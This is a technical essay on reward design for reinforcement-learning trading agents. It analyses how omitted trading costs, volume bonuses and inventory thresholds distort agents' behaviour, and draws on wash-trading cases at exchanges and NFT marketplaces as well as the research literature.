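Designers sometimes leave trading costs out of training on purpose. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) does so because the cost of a trade depends on the agent's previous position, which its state representation does not include. The paper deducts costs when it tests the agent on later data, and calls the test conservative because of this. The test is harder than the training, but the agent still learned to trade in a market where changing position cost nothing.

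*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) gives a different reason. When charged full costs from the start, its agents often settled on a constant allocation or did poorly on new data, apparently because the costs outweighed the rest of the reward while the agents were still exploring. It therefore raises the cost gradually from zero to 0.25% of the amount traded and then keeps it there. This amounts to a hidden bonus that starts at 0.25% and shrinks to zero before training ends. It seems a sensible compromise, since the agent finishes training on the true cost.

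### Seven rewards for a Bitcoin market maker

An older experiment shows what can happen when the reward omits both the spread and the fees. Sadighian (2020), in *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, trained market makers on eight days of Bitcoin data from the BitMEX exchange and tested them on the following 30 days. He compared seven rewards, with 24 runs for each, one for every combination of two learning algorithms (A2C and PPO), six sets of market data as input, and two definitions of a step (one based on time, the other on price changes). The simulator paid a 0.025% rebate on waiting orders and charged 0.075% on market orders, and the test results include both.

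| Reward | What it counts | Losing runs out of 24 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealised profit | Inventory times the change in the mid-price | 24 | −26.4% |
| Unrealised profit with fills | The same, plus gains and losses on closed positions | 17 | −10.3% |
| Asymmetric | Closed positions, part of any unrealised loss, and half a spread per fill | 22 | −12.2% |
| Asymmetric with ceiling | As above, without the half-spread and with a cap on gains | 18 | −10.2% |
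| Change in realised profit | Closed positions only | 18 | −13.5% |
| Trade completion | Whether a closed position hit a profit target or a loss limit | 13 | −5.1% |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | Unrealised profit adjusted for its variability | 18 | −11.8% |

The first reward counts only the third of the three parts of profit set out earlier. It overstates the profit from market orders by half the spread plus the fee, and it leaves out the half-spread and rebate that a waiting order earns. Both errors wrongly favour market orders. Sadighian reports that, as one would expect, the agents often used market orders to clear their inventory, made many trades with short holding periods, and lost money steadily to transaction costs.

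The second reward adds the missing items, and the agent trained on it did much better but still lost money in most runs. As written, this reward counts a price gain twice, once as it builds up and once when the agent closes the position, but counts the spread and fees only once. Trading costs therefore have half their true weight relative to price gains.

Omitted costs probably don't fully explain the losses. The differential Sharpe ratio is based on the same unrealised profit, with no spread or fees, yet agents trained on it made money in six runs. Its adjustment for variability may have restrained them, or the difference may come from something else in training. All the runs also used the same 30 days, including a sudden fall on January 19 that cost every agent between 5% and 10%, so the 24 losses are much weaker evidence than losses in 24 independent trials would be.

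The asymmetric reward includes a volume bonus. To encourage the use of waiting orders, Sadighian added half a spread for every filled order, beyond the spread the agent already earned. Agents with this bonus lost in 22 runs, compared with 18 for the version without it. But the version without the bonus also capped gains, so the bonus may not explain the difference. The bonus was also tiny. BitMEX's price step was $0.50, which at a Bitcoin price of around $8,000 makes half a spread about 0.003%, an eighth of the rebate the simulator was already paying. The model would predict little effect from so small a bonus, and this can't be checked without trade counts for each reward.

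### Newer experiments on turnover

Recent designs more often include trading costs in the reward. *Taming the Greeks* (2026), which trains portfolios of options, subtracts a fixed cost per unit of turnover from the returns its model learns to maximise. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), the currency-trading agent receives both a transaction penalty and a separate penalty for over-trading, and the designer can switch each on or off. A penalty for over-trading is a negative volume bonus, so it can also change the best policy. The paper acknowledges this danger, citing the shaping theorem, and keeps profit as the main part of the reward.

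*Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent that pays 0.10% in costs and 0.08% in slippage (the loss from trading at a worse price than expected) whenever it changes its position. The agent turned over less than its full position per day on average, which the paper attributes partly to the cost-aware reward. The reward may have helped, but the agent could rebalance only once every 25 steps, which would limit its trading under any reward. Training a second agent without the costs would show whether the reward made a difference.

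*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It trains five kinds of stock-trading agent under a baseline cost model and again under a market-impact model. The most extreme case was an agent using TD3, a common learning algorithm, with untuned settings. It turned over 19% of its portfolio a day under the baseline, at an average daily cost of $200,000, and 1% under the market-impact model, at a cost of $8,000. The paper describes the effect on total returns as only moderate, so most of the original trading had earned the agent very little.

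The tuned agents reacted far less. TD3's turnover fell from 4% to 3%, and that of PPO, the best performer, fell from 1.3% to 1.1%. Tuning could matter as much as the costs did. Under the market-impact model, it cut the turnover of another agent, SAC, from 5% to 2% and its trading costs by 82%. Since tuning alone can remove that much trading, a firm whose agent over-trades should check the tuning as well as the reward.

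## What traders did when exchanges paid for volume

An exchange that pays traders for volume has the same problem as the designer of a trading agent. It wants real liquidity but has to pay for something it can count, and trades are easy to count. Traders' responses to these payments are evidence from outside reinforcement learning about the effects of volume bonuses.

### How exchanges pay

The simplest payment is the rebate on waiting orders. On a trade of 200 shares at €100, Chi-X collected 60 cents from the incoming order, paid 40 cents to the owner of the waiting order and kept 20. Volume tiers, like the ones MEMX had, raise the rebate for members who trade more. In market-maker programmes, a firm agrees to keep orders at or near the best price for a set part of the day in return for better rates. Exchanges use these schemes to compete for orders. In a notice on govinfo, one American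 exchange justified a new tier for retail orders, starting in December 2025, on the grounds that its members can choose where to trade.

A wash trader fills its own orders, so it doesn't lose the spread, and it makes money whenever the total payments on both sides of the trade exceed the total fees. At Chi-X, a wash trade in those 200 shares would lose 20 cents. An exchange that pays out less than it collects on each trade therefore has some protection against wash trading, though tiers weaken that protection when a firm is just short of the next level.

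### Trading with oneself for rebates

The protection also fails if someone else pays the fee. In early 2021 Suyun Gu, a trader in Florida, placed waiting orders through brokers that passed the exchange's rebate on to their customers. He then filled those orders from accounts at brokers that charged nothing for incoming orders. According to the SEC (2021), which charged him with fraud, he made about 11,400 trades with himself and collected at least $668,671 in rebates, or about $59 a trade. He chose put options that were unlikely to pay out, on "meme stocks" that small investors were buying heavily, because he expected few other traders to want those options and interfere with his trades. The SEC also alleged that his false volume drew other people into options that otherwise hardly traded.

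Investment Executive reports that a federal court ruled against Gu in September 2024, finding that his trades covered three million contracts. Based on that count, he earned roughly 22 cents a contract. The court later ordered him to pay $1.3 million.

### Tokens for trades

Cryptocurrency exchanges have paid far more generously. FCoin, a Chinese exchange that opened in May 2018, repaid all trading fees in its own token, according to CoinDesk's *FCoin Crypto Exchange Draws Fire for Controversial Business Model*. It also promised 80% of each day's fee income to customers who held the token all day. As long as the token kept its price, a wash trade cost nothing, and a trader who held the tokens it earned also received a share of other customers' fees.

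FCoin soon claimed up to $17.3 billion of trades a day, while the next largest exchange had just under $1 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Byte Me*. Hacken, a security company, looked at five exchanges with similar schemes, including FCoin, and found that volume jumped on the first day of the scheme. FCoin's founder denied that the trades were fake. Reported volume can't show whether they were, because it doesn't distinguish wash trades from real ones or from trades that an exchange made up. FCoin later went bankrupt, according to Finance Magnates' *Trans-Fee Mining Bubble Finally Popped as FCoin Goes Bankrupt*.

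Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, estimated how much of the reported trading volume was fake, using trades from 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. People tend to trade in round amounts, while programs that fake trades often generate amounts with many decimals. Cong and colleagues used regulated exchanges as the benchmark for the normal share of unrounded trades, and estimated that 77.5% of volume on unregulated exchanges was fake on average. A second method used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in real-world numbers. It gave an estimate of 16.3%, which they treat as a lower bound.

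Neither number measures the effect of paying customers for volume. Cong and colleagues name FCoin's tokens as a reason to wash trade. But they did not find less false volume where fees and spreads are high, as would be expected if customers were behind most of it. They suspect that the exchanges faked much of it themselves to move up a popular website's rankings, which were based on volume.

The evidence from LooksRare is much better. LooksRare is a marketplace for NFTs, unique digital items whose owners appear in a public blockchain, so researchers can follow every sale. Each day it shared out a fixed number of its own tokens in proportion to volume. A trader with volume $a$, on a day when the whole marketplace had volume $b$, received

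$$R = \frac{a}{b}\times c$$

tokens, where $c$ is the day's total. *The Dark Side of NFTs* opened its analysis of marketplaces with the timing: NFT wash trading peaked on January 11, 2022, one day after LooksRare's launch.

In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) traced the sales of every NFT on Ethereum up to January 18, 2022. They first looked for groups of accounts that traded an NFT back to an earlier owner. This can happen innocently, so they required further evidence, such as a single account that funded the group or collected its money afterwards, or balances that summed to zero apart from transaction costs.

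| Marketplace | Tokens for volume | Total volume | Wash trades as a share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooksRare | yes | $3.9 billion | 84.8% |
| Rarible | yes | $46 million | 2.6% |
| OpenSea | no | $14.3 billion | 0.5% |
| SuperRare | no | $59 million | 0.2% |
| Decentraland | no | $19 million | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same detection method, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap between LooksRare and OpenSea. Rarible's low share shows that a reward for volume doesn't always attract many false trades. The size of the reward probably matters. In one operation on LooksRare, two accounts sold the same NFT back and forth eight times in under an hour, for a total of about $19 million. They paid 2% of that total in marketplace fees and received tokens worth 7.7% of it, which left a profit of $1.1 million.

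Of the 457 wash trading operations on LooksRare that claimed their tokens, 365 made money, and their average gain was over $1 million. La Morgia and colleagues also studied people who wash traded to push up an item's price before selling it to an outsider, and found that about half lost money after fees.

LooksRare gave out a fixed number of tokens each day, so each extra dollar of volume reduced what every dollar earned. With a 2% fee, wash trading stops being profitable once the day's total volume reaches 50 times the value of the day's tokens. A volume bonus has no such limit. In the reward of the Imitative Market Maker, for example, the rate $\beta$ stays the same however much the agent trades.

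Niu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets*, followed four marketplaces through 2023. They classed 94.5% of LooksRare's volume as wash trading, and 84.2% at X2Y2, which also paid tokens for volume. LooksRare cut its daily token rewards in stages, and over the year from January 2022 the wash-traded share of its volume fell from a peak of 98.2% to 69.5%. The drop is consistent with traders responding to the smaller rewards, although the whole NFT market shrank over the same year. LooksRare also raised its fees and limited the tokens a trader could earn in a day, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that many traders carried on.

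### An expected reward on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket appear to have responded to an expected payment before the company confirmed it in October 2025. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Many users expected it to issue a token and give it to past customers according to their activity. It charged no trading fees at the time, so even a small chance of a payment could make wash trading worthwhile.

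In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading in Polymarket's complete trading history. Wash traders and honest market makers both buy and sell rapidly, but wash traders trade mostly with each other. The method first scores each account on how consistently it closes its positions. It then repeatedly replaces each account's score with a weighted average of its initial score and the current scores of the accounts it traded with. This lowers the score of a market maker that trades with the general public, while scores stay high in a closed group of accounts that all open and close positions. Once the scores settle, the method flags trades between two high-scoring accounts.

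It flagged nearly 25% of all volume and 14% of the 1.26 million accounts that had ever traded. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, dropped below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The share also varied by subject, from 45% of volume in sports markets to 3% in markets about cryptocurrency.

Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, since no record shows for certain which trades were false. Shared display names and direct money transfers between accounts support many of the groups they found. The groups typically lost money on their trading because outsiders sometimes got to their orders first, so trading profit is an unlikely motive. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information to the market.

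### Brokers who earn commission

A stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade can profit by trading too often with a customer's money, which American regulators also call churning. They commonly use two measures to detect it. The turnover rate is the value of a year's purchases divided by the average value of the account. The cost-to-equity ratio, a year's trading costs divided by the same average, is the return the customer needs to break even. By a common rule of thumb, a turnover rate above 6 or a cost ratio above 20% suggests excessive trading. An account averaging $50,000 reaches both thresholds with $300,000 of purchases and $10,000 of costs in a year.

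The turnover rate is not useful for a market maker, which may turn over its whole inventory many times a day. The cost ratio is more promising because it measures how much an agent has to earn before the firm makes a profit.

### How an exchange should pay

Paying for trades can also produce real liquidity. In El Euch and colleagues' model, an exchange collects a fee $c$ on every incoming order and wants a market maker to narrow its spread so that more orders arrive. The exchange can see the market maker's quotes, but the contract it offers may depend only on the asset's price and the numbers of purchases and sales the market maker completes. The exchange works out how the market maker would respond to each possible contract and chooses the one that benefits the exchange most.

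The best contract pays for more than trades. The payment per fill depends on inventory: if the market maker already holds a lot of the asset, the exchange pays more for a sale and less for another purchase. The exchange also takes over part of the gains and losses on that inventory. Its share is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\eta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the market maker's aversion to risk and $\eta$ is the exchange's. If the two are equally averse, the exchange bears half the risk. In the simulations the exchange was 100 times as averse, so it bore only about 1%. The contract also includes a lump sum at the start, which the market maker gradually pays back during the session.

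El Euch and colleagues set the lump sum so that the market maker was exactly as well off as without a contract. The exchange still earned more on average, and its profit varied less. Investors also paid less on average to buy 200 shares under the contract. The contract narrowed the spread less in volatile markets.

The model also gives a simple rule for the fee. If $\sigma$ is the asset's volatility and $k$ measures how quickly fills dry up as the quotes widen, the exchange should charge about

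$$c \approx \frac{\sigma}{k} - \frac{\text{price step}}{2}$$

to get a spread of about one price step. In this version of the quoting model, $\sigma/k$ has the role that $1/k$ had earlier, the profit per fill of a market maker indifferent to risk. With the paper's numbers it equals one price step, so the fee is half a step.

The payment formula implies that wash trading would lose slightly under this contract. Over a purchase and a sale, the inventory adjustments cancel, so the market maker receives about 0.495 of a price step per trade, but filling its own orders would cost it 0.5 in fees each time. The same trades would be profitable if a broker absorbed the fee, as Gu's did. The simulations could not have shown this problem because every fill in the model comes from an outside customer.

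### The American proposal on volume pricing

The SEC's 2023 proposal would have restricted volume tiers, but not rebates as such. According to the law blog freewritings.law (2025), it would have barred exchanges from basing prices on volume for orders that members send on behalf of customers. Exchanges could have kept tiers for members' own trading if they disclosed certain information and adopted rules against evasion. Even if the SEC had adopted the proposal, an automated market maker trading its firm's own money could still have faced a reward that jumps at a monthly volume target.

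Larger exchanges opposed the plan, while smaller exchanges and consumer advocates supported it, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. The SEC withdrew it on June 17, 2025, along with 13 other proposals, and said any future action would start with a new proposal.

A separate American rule may do more to shrink rebates. In 2024 the SEC cut the maximum fee an exchange may charge for filling an incoming order to $0.001 per share, for stocks priced at $1 or more. Exchanges fund rebates largely from this fee. TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule* reports that the SEC has postponed the lower limit again, until November 2027.

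### How far traders resemble an agent

People know what a payment is for and that abusing it can get them into trouble. After some brokers closed Gu's accounts in March 2021, he lied to other brokers about his strategy and traded through accounts in other people's names. Cong and colleagues found little sign of wash trading on exchanges with a New York licence, where the penalties are severe. This could be because of fear of punishment, or because honest exchanges are more likely to apply for a licence. An agent trained only on profit and a volume bonus has no reason to hold back unless the designer adds one, so the human record may understate the danger in this respect.

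These cases may also overstate the risk of false trading by agents. Wash traders can open thousands of accounts or look for a broker that absorbs the fee. An agent with a single account, in a simulator that doesn't let it fill its own orders, has to trade back and forth with other traders and lose the spread each time. FCoin and LooksRare are also famous because their schemes went so badly, while many exchanges pay ordinary rebates without attracting false trades on nearly that scale.

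The payment was real income for wash traders, unless a court took it back as in Gu's case, so they had good reason to stop once their fees exceeded it. An agent's bonus is only a number in its reward, so the agent can keep trading long after its firm has begun to lose money.

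## How an inventory threshold leads an agent to hold risk

An inventory threshold penalizes an agent only for holdings above a cutoff. Below it, the firm still bears the risk of the position but the agent receives no penalty, so even a weak price forecast gives the agent a reason to take the largest position the threshold allows.

### Four shapes of penalty

A linear penalty increases by the same amount for every unit of inventory, starting with the first. Cheridito and Weiss use one during the trading session. At the end of the session, a market order clears only their agent's inventory beyond a set limit, and the rest is valued at the mid-price, as though selling it cost nothing.

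A quadratic penalty grows with the square of the position, so it is slight for small positions and heavy for large ones. An excess penalty is zero up to a cutoff $C$ and then penalizes each unit beyond it. A cliff penalty, which Niu and colleagues use in their reward, is also zero up to $C$, but above $C$ it applies to the whole holding.

Suppose the threshold penalty has a cutoff of 100 units and a charge of 5 cents per unit at each step, and the quadratic penalty is 0.2 cents times the square of the position at each step.

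| Inventory | Linear | Quadratic | Excess | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | €0.50 | €0.20 | none | none |
| 100 units | €5.00 | €20.00 | none | none |
| 101 units | €5.05 | €20.40 | €0.05 | €5.05 |
| 200 units | €10.00 | €80.00 | €5.00 | €10.00 |

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) used a small simulation of one stock to compare an agent penalised for holding inventory above a limit with one trained on profit alone. The penalty for each share above the limit is the full price of the stock, so in practice it is close to a ban. They also penalised the first agent for running low on cash. Over 400 episodes of at most 200 steps, the agent with the penalties earned much more and quoted narrower spreads. The agent trained on profit alone often earned exactly zero, and they suggest this was probably because it quoted prices that nobody would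 accept.

This is weak evidence for a threshold. The two agents differed in both penalties, and the paper reports rewards, spreads and episode lengths but not inventories, so it is unclear whether the agent stayed far below its limit or at it.

### What the agent chooses to hold

A simple model shows where an optimal agent would sit. Suppose it can take any position $z$ between zero and a hard limit $L$, at no trading cost, and looks one step ahead. It expects the price to rise by $m$ per unit. The cliff penalty charges $h$ per unit on the whole position once it exceeds $C$. The agent's expected reward is

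$$
\begin{cases}
m z & \text{if } z \le C,\\
(m-h)\,z & \text{if } C < z \le L.
\end{cases}
$$

Up to the cutoff, every extra unit adds $m$, so the best position in that range is exactly $C$, with a reward of $mC$. Beyond the cutoff, extra units add to the reward only if $m$ is greater than $h$. In that case the best position is $L$, with a reward of $(m-h)L$. The agent prefers $L$ to $C$ when

$$
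m > \frac{hL}{L-C}.
$$

For any weaker positive forecast, it holds exactly $C$ and never chooses a position between $C$ and $L$. If it expects the price to fall and can sell short (sell borrowed units and buy them back later), it holds $-C$ or $-L$ for the same reason.

The firm, meanwhile, cares about risk. A standard way to write its true objective is

$$
m z - \frac{a}{2}\,s^2 z^2,
$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the price change over the step and $a$ measures how much the firm dislikes risk. The term $s^2z^2$ is the variance of the profit. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best position of $m/(a s^2)$, which grows smoothly with the forecast.

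If $C = 100$, $L = 1{,}000$, $h$ = €0.05, $a = 0.001$ and $s$ = €2, and the agent expects the price to rise by one cent, the best position for the firm is 2.5 units. The agent holds 100, because 100 units earn an expected €1 and incur no penalty under the reward. The standard deviation of the firm's profit on that position is €200. Under the true objective, the step is worth −€19, compared with about €0.01 at the best position and zero with no position.

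The other penalties can be put through the same calculation.

| Expected rise per unit | Best for the firm | Linear | Excess | Cliff | True value with the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.01 | 2.5 units | 0 | 100 | 100 | −€19 |
| €0.052 | 13 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | −€14.80 |
| €0.40 | 100 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −€1,600 |
| €4.00 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | €2,000 |

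The cliff agent increases its holding from 100 units to 1,000 once the expected rise passes about 5.6 cents. In this example, it does worse for every positive forecast below €2 than an agent that always holds nothing.

A cutoff of 100 matches the firm's preferred position only when the expected rise is 40 cents. Even then, this agent goes to the limit instead of holding 100, because the forecast is strong enough to make it accept the penalty. The designer could prevent that by raising $h$ to at least 36 cents. The agent would then hold the right amount at 40 cents, but it would still hold too much for any weaker forecast and too little for any stronger one, up to the point where it jumps to the limit. A higher penalty raises the forecast needed for that jump but doesn't change how much the agent can hold without a penalty.

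The linear penalty also fails, because it makes the agent jump from no position to the limit, here at 5 cents. Expected profit and the penalty are both proportional to the position, so the agent has no reason to stop in between. A quadratic penalty gives it one, and with a coefficient of $as^2/2$ it makes the agent's reward match the firm's true objective. In real trading, all these jumps would be less abrupt, because large orders move the price and changing position costs money.

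The size of the error depends on how averse the firm is to risk. If it were a hundred times less averse, a one-cent rise would justify holding 250 units, and a cutoff of 100 units would make the agent too cautious.

### When the agent has no forecast

With $m = 0$, every position inside the band earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to build or close a position. A market maker's inventory changes with each fill, so it will wander.

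If fills of 10 units arrive at random on either side, the inventory takes about 100 fills on average to move from zero to one edge of a 100-unit band. It gets there sooner if a volume bonus brings more fills. If the agent then stops quoting on the side that would take it over the edge, its inventory is equally likely in the long run to be anywhere in the band. With the numbers above, the average risk cost to the firm is about €6.70 per step, which the reward does not include.

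An agent that plans ahead will behave a little better than one that doesn't. When its inventory is close to the threshold, one more fill could trigger a charge of over €5, so it has a reason to sell a few units early. That reason is weak when its inventory is well within the threshold.

Niu and colleagues' agent also learned from its rule-based teacher, which shifts its prices in proportion to its inventory even when the inventory is well within the limit. The agent can therefore learn from the teacher some of the caution that the reward leaves out, though the teacher's weight shrinks as training goes on. Niu and colleagues report that the trained agent's inventory fluctuated around zero on their example trading day. This doesn't contradict the model, because the agent didn't learn from the reward alone.

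### The case for a free band

Designers have good reason to dislike the linear penalty. With the numbers above, the penalty for holding a single unit is 5 cents per step, but the true risk cost is only 0.2 cents. Suppose selling the unit immediately costs 10 cents, and a customer would otherwise buy it in about five steps. Waiting would cost the agent 25 cents in penalties, so it sells immediately, and the firm pays 10 cents to avoid a risk cost of about 1 cent.

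An agent penalized from the first unit of inventory can even learn not to trade. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) built on JaxMARL-HFT, an existing simulator whose trained market maker chose not to quote between 61.1% and 97.7% of the time, depending on the random seed. The simulator's developers blamed this partly on the inventory penalty, which is smallest for an agent that holds nothing. When Lejmi removed the option not to quote, the agent moved most of its quotes several price steps away from the market, where nobody traded with it.

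Lejmi also tried the developers' suggested fix, a reward that scales with the volume traded, but it didn't help. Lejmi instead took inventory control out of the reward. A hard cap stops the position from growing past a fixed size, and an agent that has lost too much in an episode may only close positions. The redesigned agent quoted more often and lost less than the original on markets it hadn't seen. But it also had new inputs and a wider choice of quotes, Lejmi trained each design only once, and none made money on average.

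A hard cap prevents the jump to a much larger position, but it doesn't solve the problem of weak forecasts. Inventory within the cap is unpenalized, just as it is below a threshold, so the agent in the model above again builds its position up to the limit.

The other argument for a band is that it lets an agent profit from good forecasts. In one of two one-minute examples from the fuel oil market, Niu and colleagues' agent bought before a price rise, then reduced its position by pricing its sell orders more competitively than its buy orders. They wanted the threshold to allow this kind of trade. Two selected minutes can't show how often it worked, and a quadratic penalty would also allow it, with larger positions for stronger forecasts.

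An agent's behaviour can also have an inventory band when its reward has none. *Algorithmic market making in dealer markets with hedging and market impact* (Barzykin, Bergault and Guéant, 2021) models a currency dealer that can either wait for customers to reduce its position or pay to unload it in another market. The model penalises risk from the first unit of inventory, through either a quadratic or a linear charge. The best strategy still has a range of inventories in which the dealer doesn't pay to unload anything, because the cost of trading exceeds the benefit. Within that range, the dealer still adjusts its prices to attract customers who will reduce the position, which is prudent behaviour that a penalty-free band fails to reward.

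The earlier numbers suggest roughly how wide such a range should be. With a position of $z$, one more unit adds about $as^2z$, or 0.4 cents times $z$, to the risk cost of each step. If selling a unit now costs 10 cents and waiting takes five steps, the agent should wait while it holds fewer than about five units. A range of 100 units would make sense only if selling a unit cost about €2.

Barzykin and colleagues found that the range widens with the size of the dealer's customer business, since a busy dealer can expect an offsetting trade soon. *Market making by an FX dealer* (2021) shows that the width varies with risk aversion, volatility, customer business, execution costs and market impact. The paper also tested 20 strategies at each level of risk aversion, with randomly altered quotes, ranges and rates of unloading. Almost all gave a worse trade-off between risk and profit than the optimal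 strategy. A designer who writes a fixed cutoff into a reward is guessing a number that should change with the market and that the agent could have worked out from the costs.

### A threshold that moves with the agent's cash

One response is to let the threshold adapt. Fernández Vicente, Fernández and García (2023), in *Automated market maker inventory management with deep reinforcement learning*, argued that an agent with plenty of cash can afford more inventory than one with little. Fernández Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, includes the same experiments. The penalty at each step is

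$$
A\,|R|\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{|\bar z|}{\bar T}\right),
\qquad
T = D\,\frac{|\text{cash}|}{\text{average recent price}}.
$$

Here $T$ is the threshold, $\bar z$ and $\bar T$ are recent averages of the inventory and the threshold, and $A$ is the weight of the penalty. The constant $D$ sets the allowed ratio of inventory value to cash. $R$ must mean the step's profit before the penalty, since otherwise the printed formula would define the reward in terms of itself.

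In the formula, the penalty starts at the first unit of inventory, although Fernández Vicente and colleagues describe it as a penalty on inventory outside the threshold. The fraction that multiplies the profit grows with inventory until the threshold, then stays constant. If $A = 0.5$, an agent at half its threshold has a gain of $10 counted as $7.50 and a loss of $10 counted as $12.50. At the threshold, they count as $5 and $15, and the same is true at ten times the threshold.

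The agent still has some reason to avoid a huge position, because a larger inventory brings larger gains and losses, and the penalty takes a share of both. If the agent has no forecast and profits only from price changes, the expected penalty grows with the square of the inventory below the threshold but only linearly above it. In that case, the expected penalty on one more unit drops by half as the inventory crosses the threshold, although the firm would presumably want more pressure on the agent beyond that point.

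High weights cause a different problem: they penalize the agent for making money once its inventory is large enough. With $A = 2$, an agent at or above its threshold that makes $10 receives a reward of −$10, and one that makes $20 receives −$20. With $A = 100$, the reward for a profit becomes negative as soon as the inventory exceeds 1% of the threshold.

### What borrowing and short selling do to the threshold

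Because the threshold depends on cash, an agent can take a larger short position than long position before reaching it. This follows from the formula, but neither publication tests it. The agents in the experiments started with $100,000 and a share price of $1,000, and $D$ was 0.5, so the threshold began at 50 shares. Buying uses up cash and lowers the threshold, while selling short brings in cash and raises it. If the price stays the same, an agent that buys reaches the threshold at about 33 shares, and an agent that sells short reaches it at 100 shares, with three times as much risk.

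The formula uses the absolute value of cash, so an agent that owes $200,000 has the same threshold as one that has $200,000 in the bank. With $D = 0.5$, a borrower's growing debt raises the threshold, but never by enough to bring the position back under it. With $D = 2$, an agent that bought 300 shares would owe $200,000 and have a threshold of 400 shares, so it would count as within its limit. With $D = 1$, the value that both publications use to explain the idea, a short seller could never reach the threshold. For example, a short position of 1,000 shares would raise the agent's cash to $1.1 million and its threshold to 1,100 shares.

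The experiments allowed negative inventories, and the agent with a weight of 0.2 was short 183 shares on average. The agent with a weight of 0.5 held 199 shares on average, about twice what the starting cash could buy, so it apparently borrowed. Basing the threshold on net worth (cash plus the value of the inventory) would remove the loophole, since a trade at the mid-price leaves net worth unchanged.

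### Results for different weights

Fernández Vicente and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action, in ABIDES, a simulated stock market. At each step the agent picked one of 605 combinations of a buying price, a selling price and a share of its inventory to unload at once. It competed with two other market makers for the orders of 50 simulated investors, who always chose the cheapest market maker. Both rivals set their prices at random, one at every step and the other once per session. Each session lasted two simulated hours, with no trading fees, and the researchers ran five experiments of 150 sessions for each setup. The agent discounted future rewards by 40% per step, so rewards more than a few steps away had little effect on its choices.

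| Penalty weight | Final gain or loss | Average ratio of cash to inventory value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +24.50% | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | +28.05% | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | +15.27% | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | +3.69% | 1.32 |
| 1 | +1.72% | 1.48 |
| 1.5 | +5.60% | 1.39 |
| 2 | +0.85% | 3.06 |
| 5 | −0.18% | 11.62 |
| 10 | +0.57% | 7.96 |
| 100 | +0.11% | 59.34 |

A small weight did not reduce profit and may have increased it. At weights of 0.5 and above, profit mostly fell as the weight rose, and the agent quoted less competitive prices, traded less and unloaded more of its inventory at once. Caution explains part of this. At weights above 1, penalizing profitable steps could also have contributed, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

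With $D = 0.5$, an agent exactly at its threshold has a cash-to-inventory ratio of 2. Only agents with weights of 2 or more averaged above that ratio, and they made almost nothing. All the agents that made more than 1% averaged below it, even though moments with hardly any inventory push the average up. They seem to have spent much of their time beyond the threshold, where the penalty's fraction no longer grows.

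An agent with a ratio close to 1 may also be taking more risk than the ratio suggests. It could have half its wealth in cash and half in shares. But it could also have borrowed or sold short many times its own wealth, because the debt or the cash raised would then roughly equal the value of the position. The average positions at weights of 0.2 and 0.5 suggest the second explanation.

Fernández Vicente and colleagues also compared their reward with three others in the same market. An agent with a linear penalty gained 1.02% and was short by 32 shares on average. One with a damped-profit reward, which gives gains on inventory less weight than losses, gained 17.27% and held 2,975 shares. The third reward counted only the spread earned on trades, minus the cost of unloading inventory, and ignored changes in the inventory's value. That agent held 16,569 shares on average, worth more than $16 million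 at the opening price, and ended with a small loss.

The comparison is biased toward the adaptive threshold because its designers tried several weights for it, but only one each for the linear and damped rewards, copied from earlier papers. A gentler linear penalty might have done much better. The averages can also understate risk, because large long and short positions cancel out.

*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* notes that the penalty weight doesn't respond to volatility, a limitation that fits the model above. When the standard deviation of price changes doubles, the best position for a given forecast falls to a quarter of its size. The adaptive penalty only doubles, because it scales with the size of each gain or loss. The thesis later trains agents with separate objectives for profit and inventory, which it found to work better.

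### Limits that count losses but not their size

Banks use a limit with a similar flaw. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. A manager with a value-at-risk limit must keep the chance of ending below a set floor at or under that probability, but the limit doesn't restrict how far below the floor the portfolio can fall.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives how a rational, risk-averse investor would behave under such a limit. When markets do well, the investor behaves much like one with no limit. When they do moderately badly, the investor ends exactly at the floor, having paid for protection against falling below it. In the worst outcomes, whose combined probability is exactly what the limit permits, the investor has no protection, because it would be the most expensive to buy and the limit doesn't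 require it.

The investor then loses more in the worst outcomes than one with no limit, because protecting against other outcomes has used up some of the money. In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, these losses were 1% to 10% larger. When the investor's final wealth does not exceed the floor, it is either at the floor or far below it, much as the cliff agent holds 100 units or 1,000 and nothing in between. While it is still uncertain whether the investor will end above the floor, the limit can also lead them to bet more on shares than an unrestricted investor would.

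They propose limiting the expected size of the loss below the floor, measured at today's value. An investor under this rule still accepts some losses in the worst outcomes, but they are smaller than an unrestricted investor's, and the share of wealth held in stocks is never larger. For one typical investor with a three-month horizon, losses in the worst outcomes were almost twice as large under a 5% value-at-risk limit as under a rule limiting expected losses to 1% of initial wealth. Across all the examples, this ratio ranged from just above 1 to about 16.

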